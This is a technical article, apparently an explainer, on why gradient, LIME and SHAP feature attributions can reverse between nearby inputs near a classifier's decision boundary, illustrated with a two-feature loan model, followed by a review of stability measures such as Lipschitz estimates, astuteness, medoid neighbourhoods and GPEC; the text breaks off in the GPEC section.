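# Unstable feature attributions near decision boundaries, and explanation methods that examine the neighbourhood

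## How local attributions work, and how two neighbours can get opposite rankings

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications into approvals and refusals, or scans into malignant and benign. Most classifiers compute a score from the input and compare it with a threshold. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. One can draw this boundary as a curve when the inputs have two features, but not when they have two hundred. People who rely on the classifier usually see only the predicted class and perhaps a probability.

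A common way to explain a prediction is a feature attribution, a list of numbers showing how much each input feature contributed to it. The feature ranking orders the features by the absolute size of those numbers. An attribution is local when it explains a single prediction rather than the model as a whole. A lender might use one to explain why it refused a loan. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) imagine a doctor who chooses a biopsy site from the part of an image that the attribution marks as important.

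Two inputs with the same predicted class can receive opposite rankings even when they differ by less than anyone would notice. Both uses assume that a nearly identical applicant or image would come with nearly the same list. Stability is the degree to which nearby inputs receive similar attributions, and understanding why it breaks down requires knowing what the attribution methods compute.

### Gradients, LIME and SHAP

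The simplest attribution is the gradient of the score, which gives the rate at which the score changes when one feature moves by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of coefficients, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats it as the natural analogue of those coefficients for a deep network. Computing the gradient involves no random numbers. Its weakness is that it depends only on the immediate surroundings of the input. The paper gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature accounts for the whole difference between the output of 1 there and the output of 0 at the origin.

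Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, replaced the infinitesimal step with a neighbourhood, meaning a set of generated inputs around the one to explain. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It fits a surrogate model, usually a linear one, that imitates the classifier within the neighbourhood:

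1. Perturb the input $x$ to get some thousands of variants. For a text, LIME deletes words at random; for an image, it greys out patches; for a row in a table, it draws new feature values.
2. Query the classifier for its output $f(z)$ on every variant $z$.
3. Weight each variant by its closeness to $x$, with $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off.
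4. Fit a linear model $g$ that makes the weighted squared error $\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z))^2$ as small as possible, usually with a cap on the number of features it may use.
5. Read the coefficients of $g$ as the attribution.

The surrogate's fidelity is how closely $g$ matches $f$ in that neighbourhood. Ribeiro and colleagues warned from the start that if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to $x$, there may be no faithful linear surrogate.

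For tabular data, the neighbourhood is less local than the name suggests. According to Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME*, the method draws each feature from a normal distribution with that feature's mean and standard deviation, so the samples gather around the centre of the training data and only their weights depend on $x$. The Python implementation sets the kernel width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. There is no known good way to choose this width, and the chapter includes a one-feature example in which changing it can reverse the sign of the surrogate's slope.

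SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, starts from a comparison. It takes the difference between the prediction at $x$ and the prediction at some reference, and divides that difference among the features by a rule from cooperative game theory, the Shapley value. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the features in the set $S$ have their values from $x$ and all others have reference values. With $d$ features in a set $N$, feature $i$ receives

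$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Shapley values are based on switching the features one at a time, in some order, from their reference values to their values in $x$. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that feature is switched, taken over all possible orders. The values always add up to the prediction at $x$ minus the prediction at the reference.

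Lundberg and Lee proved that, given $v$, no other additive attribution satisfies three conditions they considered desirable. However, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the proof leaves the choice of $v$ open. Much of the disagreement among Shapley-based explanations comes from that choice. The reference can be a single input or a data set to average over. The values that stand in for absent features can come from the data at large, which is the default in the widely used Kernel SHAP, or only from data points that agree with $x$ on the features present. These two choices generally give the same attributions only when the features are independent. An exact calculation needs $2^d$ evaluations of $v$, which is infeasible beyond about 20 features except for special model types, so software usually samples. Kernel SHAP samples sets of features and fits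 a weighted linear regression to the results, so it is closely related to LIME but uses different weights.

### Two loan applicants

Suppose a bank's model uses two numbers. The income margin $x_1$ is the amount by which an applicant's income exceeds the bank's minimum, and the debt margin $x_2$ is the amount by which their debt stays under the bank's maximum, both on a common scale. The score is the smaller of the two,

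$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2),$$

and the bank approves the loan when the score is above 0. Applicant A has margins (0.2, 0.3) and applicant B has (0.3, 0.2). The bank approves both with the same score, 0.2.

For A, the income margin is the smaller one, so near A the score equals $x_1$ and the gradient is (1, 0). For B, the gradient is (0, 1). The explanations therefore give all the weight to income for A and to debt for B.

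For the Shapley values, take as the reference an applicant with comfortable margins, (1, 1), whose score is 1. Start with A and switch the income margin first: the score falls from 1 to 0.2, a change of −0.8, and switching the debt margin afterwards changes nothing. In the other order the debt margin takes the score from 1 to 0.3, a change of −0.7, and the income margin then takes it down another 0.1. Averaging the two orders gives

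$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.8 - 0.1) = -0.45, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0.7) = -0.35,$$

which add up to −0.8, the gap between A's score and the reference score. For B the same arithmetic with the features exchanged gives (−0.35, −0.45). So the Shapley ranking reverses too.

Both calculations are correct. A slightly higher income margin would raise A's score and a slightly higher debt margin would not, while the reverse is true for B. Ghorbani and colleagues interpret their own results on neural networks in the same way. In their view, the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both inputs, and the difference between the two maps comes from the network. On this view, an unstable attribution accurately describes a model whose behaviour changes over a short distance.

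Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, think that whether this is a good explanation depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model probably wants an exact trace from output to input, quirks included. Someone who wants to learn about the thing being modelled needs to know which features matter consistently in the area, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that explanations for that purpose may have to be more stable than the model itself. In the loan example, a loan officer checking the formula wants to see (1, 0). But an applicant who concludes from (1, 0) that debt is irrelevant is wrong, since a fall of 0.3 in A's debt margin would bring A down to the threshold.

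### Where the reversal comes from

The graph of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ consists of two flat planes that meet in a fold along the line $x_1 = x_2$. The gradient is constant on each side of the fold. A has the same gradient as an applicant at (0.2, 5), and even as one at (−3, 4), whom the bank refuses, so the gradient stays the same on a straight path from A across the decision boundary to that applicant. B is only 0.14 from A, but the gradient ranks the two features in the opposite order there, solely because B is on the other side of the fold.

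Neural networks ordinarily contain folds like this. The loan score can be written as $x_1 - \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$, a network with a single hidden unit of the most common type (a rectified linear unit, or ReLU). The fold is the line where that unit switches on, and a large network has a great many such folds. Ghorbani and colleagues describe the resulting decision boundaries as roughly piecewise linear with many transitions. They illustrate fragility with a picture much like the loan example, in which a small step past a bend turns the gradient from horizontal to vertical.

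In a smooth model the same thing happens gradually. If the input moves by $\delta$, the gradient changes by approximately $H\delta$, where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives and measures curvature. This approximation fails in a model with sharp folds, because $H$ is zero on the flat parts and does not exist on the folds. Ghorbani and colleagues had this problem when they searched for perturbations that would change the attributions of ReLU networks, so they computed their search directions on a smoothed copy of the network. The perturbations they found also changed the original network's attributions.

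The ranking of the Shapley values would have reversed even without the bend in the bank's rule. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the value of feature $j$ as $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, its weight times its distance from the reference mean. If the bank's rule were the plain sum $x_1 + x_2$, which has no bend, and the reference stayed at (1, 1), A would get (−0.8, −0.7) and B would get (−0.7, −0.8). The ranking reverses because A's income margin is farther from the reference than A's debt margin, while for B the debt margin is farther.

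The two methods differ in how much their attributions change. Between A and B, each Shapley value moves by 0.1, exactly as much as each margin, while the gradient jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1). If the applicants are closer together, at (0.249, 0.251) and (0.251, 0.249), the gradients are still (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the Shapley values for the first applicant are −0.3765 and −0.3745, practically a tie. A ranking does not show the size of these changes, which is one reason researchers often prefer to divide the change in attribution by the change in input. The largest such ratio around a point is the local Lipschitz estimate.

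Logistic regression shows that closeness to a boundary is not enough by itself to make gradients unstable. The model computes $s = w \cdot x + b$ and turns it into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The gradient of that probability is

$$\nabla p = p\,(1-p)\,w.$$

In logistic regression, the gradient of the predicted probability is a positive multiple of the weight vector $w$ at every input. With weights (2, 1), the gradient is (0.5, 0.25) on the decision boundary and about (0.02, 0.01) where the probability is 0.99. The first feature's gradient is always twice the second's, so crossing the boundary doesn't change their ranking.

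Ghorbani and colleagues nonetheless present a model of this form, a weighted sum followed by a non-linear function $g$, as the simplest one in which a perturbation can disturb the explanation. They calculate the relative change in each feature's importance as $(w \cdot \delta)\, g''/g'$ and show that it can grow with the number of features. They are right about the size of the change, but it is the same for every feature, so all the importances grow or shrink by the same proportion and their ranking does not change. Dividing each importance by the total, as they do in their own experiments, would cancel the effect.

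Early evidence on LIME and SHAP is consistent with this. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied both to two classifiers trained on a synthetic data set with two features. For a linear support vector machine, whose boundary is a straight line, the explanations of nearby points were stable. For a two-layer neural network on the same task, they varied considerably between some neighbours, and LIME and SHAP often disagreed with each other. The illustration used only a handful of points, so it is weak evidence on its own. The stable SHAP values for the linear model are compatible with the reversal under $x_1 + x_2$, because Shapley values in a linear model change slowly between nearby points, and two features swap ranks only where their contributions are almost equal.

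### Why bends matter most near the boundary

If folds cause the opposite rankings and can lie anywhere, it is not obvious why the decision boundary deserves particular concern. In the loan model, the fold runs along the entire line $x_1 = x_2$. Applicants at (5.2, 5.3) and (5.3, 5.2) are far from refusal, but their gradients are as opposed as those of A and B.

Converting the score to a probability can make the jump in attributions at the fold much larger near the decision boundary than far from it. Many classifiers pass the score through a steep S-shaped curve, and users often want the probability explained. Suppose the bank reports $p = 1/(1+e^{-10 f})$. By the chain rule, the gradient of $p$ is the gradient of the score times $10\,p(1-p)$. This factor is 2.5 on the boundary, about 1.05 for A and B, and about 0.00006 for an applicant at (1.2, 1.3). Crossing the fold between A and B therefore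 swaps an attribution of (1.05, 0) for one of (0, 1.05). Crossing it between (1.2, 1.3) and (1.3, 1.2) swaps two vectors that are both close to zero, so a user who looks at sizes would see no important features at either point.

This argument does not apply to the raw score, where the fold is equally sharp along its whole length. It also fails if the attributions are normalised or ranked, because both steps discard their overall size. Dividing by the total, for example, turns (0.00006, 0) back into (1, 0). The argument does not carry over directly to Shapley values either, because they also depend on the reference. If the bank is almost certain to refuse the reference applicant, the Shapley values for an applicant deep inside the approval region divide a difference of almost 1 among the features, however flat the curve is around that applicant.

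The shape of the boundary also matters. In the loan model, the boundary consists of two half-lines, one where the income margin is zero and one where the debt margin is zero, which meet at a right angle at (0, 0). The fold reaches the boundary at this corner. An applicant at (0.01, 2) is close to a straight stretch of the boundary, and no small move will change which margin determines the decision. An applicant at (0.01, 0.02) is just as close to refusal but is also very close to the fold, so a small move can change which margin determines the decision.

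### Three causes that are easy to confuse

Two explanations can differ because the model's function bends between two inputs. They can also differ because the method involves randomness, because the input moved, or because the method compared the input with something different.

Resampling variance is how much an explanation changes when the same method runs again on the same input with new random samples. It affects sampled Shapley values but not gradients. In the loan example, suppose the software estimates A's values by drawing feature orders at random, as it would have to with many features. Each draw yields either (−0.8, 0) or (−0.1, −0.7), which rank the features in opposite orders. The average wrongly puts the debt margin first in about 38% of runs with ten draws and about 7% with a hundred. The estimator's variance is inversely proportional to the number of draws, so halving the typical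 error takes four times the computation.

LIME can have the same problem. Molnar's chapter says that, in his experience, repeating the sampling can produce different explanations, although Ribeiro and colleagues described the method in 2016 as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant samples get little weight. This is easy to check by running the method again with another random seed and changing nothing else, as the online chapter *LIME and Sampling* does for a simple non-linear function.

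A and B are different inputs, so drawing more samples does not make their attributions agree. With unlimited samples and a narrow neighbourhood, LIME gives (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B on every run.

The remaining cause is a change of neighbourhood or reference data, which can change the explanation even when the applicant's data stay the same and no randomness is involved. Sarpong and Commey give a minimal example, the function $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With the reference (0, 0), each feature receives 1/2. With the reference (1, 0), integrated gradients (a method that accumulates the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input) gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. They argue that both attributions are valid because each describes a different comparison.

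The loan model behaves in the same way. If the weighted samples form a bell curve around the applicant, and there are enough of them that sampling noise is negligible, the coefficient for the income margin in LIME's surrogate equals the weighted share of samples in which the income margin is the smaller one. The table gives these coefficients for three widths (the standard deviation of the bell curve), along with Shapley values for three references.

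| Method and setting | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Linear surrogate, width 0.02 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) |
| Linear surrogate, width 0.1 | (0.76, 0.24) | (0.24, 0.76) |
| Linear surrogate, width 1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) |
| Shapley values, reference (1, 1) | (−0.45, −0.35) | (−0.35, −0.45) |
| Shapley values, reference (0, 0) | (0.10, 0.10) | (0.10, 0.10) |
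| Shapley values, reference (1, 0.1) | (−0.05, 0.15) | (0.00, 0.10) |

With a reference applicant whose margins are (1, 0.1), A's debt margin moves to the top of the ranking, so A and B have the same top feature. With a reference of (0, 0), the two features tie for both applicants. For Shapley values, then, the reversal between A and B depends on the reference applicant as well as on the bank's model. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) respond to this dependence in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* with Neighbourhood SHAP, a variant that draws the reference from inputs close to the one being explained.

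The surrogate rows show a trade-off between stability and accuracy at the point being explained. At width 1 the two applicants get almost the same explanation because the surrogate averages over both sides of the fold, which a clustering method would separate. As a result, its coefficient of 0.47 for A's debt margin describes a sensitivity that A's score does not have at A. LIME's default width for two features is about 1.06 standard deviations. If each margin has a standard deviation of 1 in the training data, this is close to width 1 and more than seven times the distance between the applicants.

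## Measuring how much attributions change between nearby inputs

The loan example shows that two close applicants can get opposite feature rankings. A bank would need a stability score to find out how often this happens with its own model and whether another explanation method would do better. Researchers have proposed several scores, and two of them can give different results for the same pair of inputs because they compare attributions differently or define neighbours differently.

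### The local Lipschitz estimate

When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared a linear support vector machine with a small neural network on two-feature data, they judged stability by looking at bar charts. They considered this subjective, and infeasible with many features, so they introduced the local Lipschitz estimate. With $\phi(x)$ as the attribution at $x$ and $\epsilon$ as the largest distance at which an input still counts as a neighbour, it is

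$$\hat L(x) = \max_{0 < \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}.$$

An estimate of 5 means that for some neighbour the attribution changes five times as much as the input. A second version takes the maximum only over real data points within $\epsilon$ of $x$. It suits categorical features, where a tiny continuous change has no meaning, and it needs only the attributions of the test set. The continuous version requires a search, for which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses earlier results to choose each trial input. They allowed 200 evaluations per search, or 40 for the slower LIME and SHAP. A search can miss the worst neighbour, so its result is a lower bound on the true maximum.

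For tabular data, they trained a random forest on each of several data sets from the public UCI repository and explained test points with LIME and SHAP. The sample was 200 points per data set according to the text, but 100 according to the caption. They plotted the estimates by method and data set without tabulating them, and illustrated the problem with two extremely close entries from the Boston housing data that received considerably different attributions. Random forests are a hard case for this score because a forest's output is constant except where an input crosses one of the trees' thresholds, and there it jumps. If the attribution jumps too, a test point very close to a threshold can get a very large estimate even when the jump is small.

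Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied seven attribution methods to a network that recognises handwritten digits. Slight random noise barely changed the predicted probability but greatly changed some explanations, especially those from LIME and from occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records the effect on the output. When they searched for the worst perturbation instead, the explanations from all seven methods changed significantly, LIME's most of all. They also found two versions of a photograph of a bull mastiff that look the same and have nearly equal predicted probabilities (0.7308 and 0.7307) but very different gradient maps. They concluded that perturbation methods such as LIME are more prone to instability than gradient methods.

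An unknown part of LIME's apparent instability may be sampling noise. LIME draws new random samples on each run, so two runs at almost the same input give slightly different attributions even where the model is flat. Dividing that difference by a very small distance produces a large ratio. The paper does not mention holding the random samples fixed.

### Ratios and rankings

Applicants A and B are 0.141 apart. Their gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are 1.41 apart, so the ratio of attribution distance to input distance is 10. Their Shapley values with reference (1, 1) are 0.141 apart, so the ratio is 1, although the feature ranking reverses between A and B under both methods.

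The reverse mismatch also occurs. In logistic regression, the gradient ranks the features in the same order at every input, but with large weights of (20, 10), the gradient of the probability falls by a factor of 26, from (5, 2.5) on the decision boundary to about (0.20, 0.10) at a distance of 0.21.

| Inputs | Method | Ratio | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Gradient | 10 | Reverses |
| A and B | Shapley values | 1 | Reverses |
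| (0.249, 0.251) and (0.251, 0.249) | Gradient | 500 | Reverses |
| (0.249, 0.251) and (0.251, 0.249) | Shapley values | 1 | Reverses |
| Logistic regression, probabilities 0.5 and 0.99 | Gradient | 26 | Stays the same |

The distance between attribution vectors and the change in feature ranking measure different things, and which one matters depends on what the user sees. If the two largest Shapley values are nearly equal and swap places, an analyst who reads the numbers will hardly notice, but an applicant who receives only the main reason for a decision will get a different one.

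The ratio also depends on the units of the features. Suppose the bank switches to a smaller currency unit, which multiplies both margins by 10, and leaves the score unchanged. The distance between A and B grows tenfold and each entry of the gradient shrinks tenfold, so the gradient's ratio falls from 10 to 0.1. The Shapley values do not change, so their ratio falls only from 1 to 0.1. The two methods now look equally stable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call the estimate unitless and recommend using it only to compare methods, but the change of unit alters that comparison.

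Agarwal and colleagues proposed relative measures in 2022, partly because the 2018 estimate assumes that the model behaves similarly at two close inputs. These measures divide the relative change in the explanation by the change in the input, in the model's internal representation, or in its raw output (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026, *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*). The output version would have trouble with A and B because their explanations differ but their scores are both 0.2, which makes the denominator zero.

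### What a smooth classifier guarantees

A maximum can come from one freakish neighbour. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, replaced it with a probability. Explainer astuteness is the probability that two inputs from the data distribution, given that they lie within a distance $r$ of each other, have attributions that differ by at most $\lambda$ times the distance between the inputs:

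$$A_{r,\lambda} = P\bigl(\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\| \le \lambda\,\|x-x'\| \;\big|\; \|x-x'\| \le r\bigr).$$

With $\lambda = 2$, the pair A and B counts against the gradient and in favour of the Shapley values.

Khan and colleagues proved that this probability stays high when the classifier is smooth. If, for pairs within $r$, the classifier's output changes by at most $L$ times the distance with probability at least $1-\alpha$, then the astuteness of SHAP is at least $1-\beta$ for $\lambda = 2\sqrt{d}\,L$. Here $d$ is the number of features, distances are Euclidean, and $\beta$ is at least as large as $\alpha$. The proof uses the fact that setting the same features to zero in both inputs cannot push them further apart, so moving from $x$ to $x'$ changes every output that goes into a Shapley value by at most $L$ times the distance. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between an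 output with the feature and one without it. Each difference changes by at most $2L$ times the distance, and so does their average, because the weights add up to 1. Combining the $d$ Shapley values into one vector gives the factor $\sqrt{d}$.

The argument assumes that the classifier is smooth on inputs with some features set to zero, as well as on real inputs. Khan and colleagues therefore assume that the data distribution includes these masked inputs, but that they are very rare compared with inputs that contain no zeros. Under that assumption, $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$. A bank that has measured smoothness only on real applicants has no evidence that the model is smooth for applicants whose debts the software has set to zero, yet the theorem relies on this. For methods that remove one feature at a time, the paper gives the same constant without the extra assumption. For RISE, which averages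 the output over random masks, the paper proves the result only when the classifier is smooth with certainty.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, covered more ways of removing a feature. They assume that the output changes by at most $L$ times the distance everywhere. If the method replaces absent features with fixed reference values, or averages over values from the data at large, then

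$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\,L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

for Shapley values and for methods that leave out one feature at a time. If it draws the absent features only from data that agree with the features present, $L$ becomes $L + 2BM$. Here $B$ is the largest absolute value a prediction can take, and $M$ limits how fast the distribution of the absent features shifts as the present ones change. With independent features $M$ is 0. For two standardised, normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, their formula gives an $M$ of about 1.5, so with predictions between 0 and 1 the extra term is about 3.1. At a correlation of 0.99 it is about 10. Drawing realistic replacement values thus weakens the guarantee for nearby inputs, although Lin and colleagues also prove that it strengthens the guarantee against a different threat, changes to the model that only show on unrealistic inputs.

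In the loan model $L$ is 1 and $d$ is 2, so the bound on the ratio for Shapley values is 2.83. The largest ratio that any pair of applicants produces with the reference (1, 1) is about 1.14. The guarantee holds with room to spare, and the ranking of A and B reverses anyway, because a limit on distances does not prevent a swap between two close values. The bound does not cover the gradient at all. As Lin and colleagues point out, gradient methods need the model's gradient to change smoothly, and at a fold it jumps. (A related theorem covers SmoothGrad and C-LIME, which average over perturbed copies of the input.)

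Experiments support the direction of these results more than their numerical bounds. Khan and colleagues trained a four-layer network with a strong limit, a weak limit and no limit on its smoothness constant, and the explanations were most stable with the strong limit. Lin and colleagues found that weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, had a similar effect on Shapley values. But the astuteness Khan and colleagues measured was often far higher than the guaranteed level. Lin and colleagues call their own bounds overly conservative in many cases, because the bounds depend on the model's worst behaviour anywhere.

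Astuteness can also rank methods directly, and the ranking turns out to depend on the model. Khan and colleagues computed it for $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1.1 on four benchmark data sets and reported the area under the curve, where higher means more stable:

| Data set | Neural network: SHAP | Neural network: LIME | Logistic regression: SHAP | Logistic regression: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.198 | 0.379 | 0.209 | 0.029 |
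| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 0.130 | 0.506 | 0.177 | 0.045 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.276 | 0.515 | 0.160 | 0.352 |
| Adult (income) | 0.085 | 0.206 | 0.114 | 0.042 |

LIME is ahead on all four data sets for the neural network, and SHAP is ahead on three of the four for logistic regression. Like the Lipschitz ratio, these areas favour methods that produce smaller attributions, because the differences between those attributions are smaller too. A method that returned zero for every feature would get a perfect score, and Lin and colleagues exclude such solutions from their analysis as meaningless. On tabular data, LIME's software can sort feature values into bins before fitting the surrogate. Two inputs in the same bins then get the same explanation, while two arbitrarily close inputs on either side of a bin's edge may get completely different ones. Khan and colleagues concede that this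 version of LIME would not be astute however smooth the classifier was.

### Which inputs count as neighbours

All these scores depend on the choice of neighbourhood. The fold in the loan model is 0.071 from applicant A at its closest, so with $\epsilon = 0.05$ no neighbour lies beyond it, and the gradient's local Lipschitz estimate at A is 0. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ the estimate is 20, because the worst neighbour is an applicant just across the fold near (0.25, 0.25), closer to A than B is. In one of their experiments, Khan and colleagues set $r$ to the median distance between training points, so about half of all pairs counted as close. Sarpong and Commey list the definition of the local neighbourhood among five mathematical choices that determine what an attribution means, and they want studies to report it.

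The direction of the step matters as well as its length. Random noise can produce combinations of values that never occur in the data, where the classifier has had no training and may behave erratically. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, generate neighbours that stay close to the observed data:

1. Divide a validation set into clusters of about ten points with k-medoids, an algorithm that represents each cluster by one of its own members, the medoid.
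2. For each medoid, list the five nearest other medoids.
3. To perturb an input, find its cluster and pick one of the five medoids on that list at random.
4. Move each numerical feature a small random fraction of the way towards that medoid's value, 5% on average by default. Copy each categorical value from the medoid with a probability of 5%.
5. Generate at least 100 such neighbours and discard those for which the predicted class changes. Tune the settings so that at least 95% remain on average.

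The robustness score is the average Spearman correlation between an input's explanation and those of its neighbours. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree and −1 when one reverses the other. The range given in the paper is 0 to 1, but the score would be negative for an input if its neighbours' explanations mostly reversed its ranking of features.

This score would barely reflect the reversal between A and B. If the procedure picks B as the medoid, a 5% step towards it takes A to (0.205, 0.295), where the income margin is still the smaller one. The order changes only after A has moved halfway to B, so the score is 1. With the paper's alternative, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 8% of the neighbours land beyond the fold and the score is 0.84. Both scores exceed 0.80, the default threshold for calling an explanation robust. If B itself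 were the only neighbour, the score would be −1.

Vascotto and colleagues tested the procedure on neural networks for eight tabular data sets. They left out LIME, SHAP and plain gradients because these were already known to be unstable, and used three methods designed for neural networks: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layerwise relevance propagation (LRP). The last two pass the output score backwards through the network's layers. The team combined the three explanations once as a weighted average of the rankings and once as a plain mean of the attributions. They called a point robust if its own score and the score predicted from nearby validation points both reached 0.80, and uncertain if only its own score did.

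To check the scores without a known right answer, they trained three networks of different sizes on each data set and looked at where the networks disagreed about the class. They assumed that explanations and predictions are unstable in the same areas. The disagreement columns below use the combined ranking and count uncertain points as robust.

| Data set | Robust points, combined ranking | Robust points, mean | Networks disagree, robust points | Networks disagree, other points |
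|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beans | 74.6% | 93.0% | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| Cancer | 62.0% | 100.0% | 8.1% | 7.7% |
| Mushroom | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White wine | 7.5% | 56.5% | 5.9% | 7.6% |
| Adult | 63.4% | 72.6% | 6.2% | 19.3% |
| Bank | 65.2% | 44.6% | 4.0% | 9.8% |
| HELOC | 62.8% | 60.6% | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Ocean | 79.1% | 53.5% | 14.8% | 19.7% |

On the adult, bank and HELOC data, the networks disagreed more than twice as often at points with low scores, which is decent evidence that the score measures something real. On the beans and cancer data there was practically no difference. The mushroom data fit the assumption poorly, since all three networks classify every mushroom correctly but hardly any explanation passes the threshold. Vascotto and colleagues attribute this to using one threshold for all data sets. The share of robust points also depends heavily on how the explanations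 are combined, ranging from 7.5% to 56.5% for white wine, so such a figure means little unless the study also states how it obtained the ranking.

Realistic neighbours gave higher scores than random ones, but this doesn't show that they are better neighbours. Vascotto and colleagues had listed higher scores for realistic neighbours as a property of a good estimator, and they did not use equal step lengths in the two schemes. Disagreement between networks is a fairer test. It measures the probability that a point on which the networks agree scores higher than one on which they disagree. With the combined ranking, this probability was higher for the medoid neighbours on five of the seven data sets where it exists. On the adult data, random noise did clearly better, at 0.83 against 0.70.

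*Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets* (Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a network that predicts frost damage in Polish municipalities from eight weather variables. Replacing the medoid neighbours with random ones changed the robustness scores of integrated gradients more for frost events, which made up only 1% of the data, than for ordinary days. With medoid neighbours, the average scores on frost events were 0.98 for DeepLIFT, 0.89 for integrated gradients, 0.79 for a combination of three methods and 0.77 for LRP. The network's F1 score for frost, which combines the share of frost events it caught with the share of its frost predictions that were right, was only 0.51 on the test set, so many of these stable explanations belong to wrong predictions.

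In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) extended the test to nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests, and the nearest-neighbour classifier was the least robust on average. However, each type of model had its own attribution method, so the result could be due to the method as much as the model.

### Whether the ranking would survive a rerun

A comparison of two inputs takes each ranking at face value, so it counts a swap caused by resampling variance as a difference between the inputs. In August 2026, Conti and colleagues proposed a check on the ranking at a single input. They run the method many times on that input and get a distribution of scores for each feature. For two features with distributions $p$ and $q$, the separability is

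$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)},$$

which is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features among which every pair reaches a chosen separability, 0.9 in their experiments. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation, this requires the means to be about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

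Applicant A's two Shapley values differ by 0.1 in size, and estimating them from a single random feature order gives each a standard deviation of 0.35. Averaging over 88 orders narrows the distributions just enough for the measure to reach the 0.9 threshold, but about one run in twelve would still rank the debt margin first. The measure is computed from each feature's distribution separately, whereas within a run the two values always add up to −0.8, so when one is too large the other is too small. The threshold is therefore less strict than it looks for methods whose attributions have a fixed total.

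Conti and colleagues explained 50 inputs from each of four tabular data sets, repeating each explanation 50 times. They compared LIME, SHAP, random scores, and DiCE, which generates altered inputs with a different prediction and derives feature importances from them. For random forests, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME on every input in the churn and diabetes data, on 96% in the mobile-phone data, and on 74% in the heart-disease data. SHAP returned practically identical values on every run for the churn and diabetes data, so sampling noise cannot explain a difference between the SHAP values of two inputs in those data sets. DiCE often did little better than random scores. Five runs per input gave nearly the same separability as 50, except on the mobile-phone data, where five runs overstated it.

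Identifying the top features as a group can be easier than ranking them. For LIME on the churn data, the top four features were separable from the rest in about 30% of cases, and the top six in about 60%. When the top six are separable, an explanation could name them without ranking them.

Conti and colleagues stress that a high $k$ does not make an explanation correct, since a method that returned the same arbitrary but distinct numbers on every run would get the maximum $k$. The measure also doesn't replace a comparison between neighbours, because with enough samples the Shapley values of A and B both reach the maximum of 2 despite having opposite rankings.

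## Whether explanations are least reliable near the decision boundary

*Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) begins with the example of a model that diagnoses a disease from cholesterol level and sodium intake. Two patients have similar values for both and get the same prediction, but the gradient gives each a different top feature because the decision boundary winds back and forth nearby. With a smoother boundary, the two explanations agree.

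GPEC (Gaussian Process Explanation Uncertainty) gives each attribution an uncertainty estimate that depends partly on the shape of the nearby decision boundary. It works with any classifier and any attribution method.

### How GPEC estimates uncertainty

GPEC combines two sources of uncertainty. Function approximation uncertainty is noise from the attribution method, such as resampling variance. GPEC takes it from the method's error estimate or measures it by running the method repeatedly on the same input, and sets it to zero for a deterministic method like the gradient. Boundary-aware uncertainty reflects how much one input's explanation reveals about another's. Hill and colleagues expect an explanation to reveal less when the boundary near the two inputs is complicated.

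They measure complexity by distances along the boundary. The geodesic distance $d_{geo}$ between two boundary points is the length of the shortest path that stays on the boundary. On a flat boundary it equals the straight-line distance, and any bend makes it longer. Since most inputs are not on the boundary, GPEC links each input to a sample of boundary points:

1. Find boundary points $m_1, \dots, m_J$ by searching between inputs of different classes.
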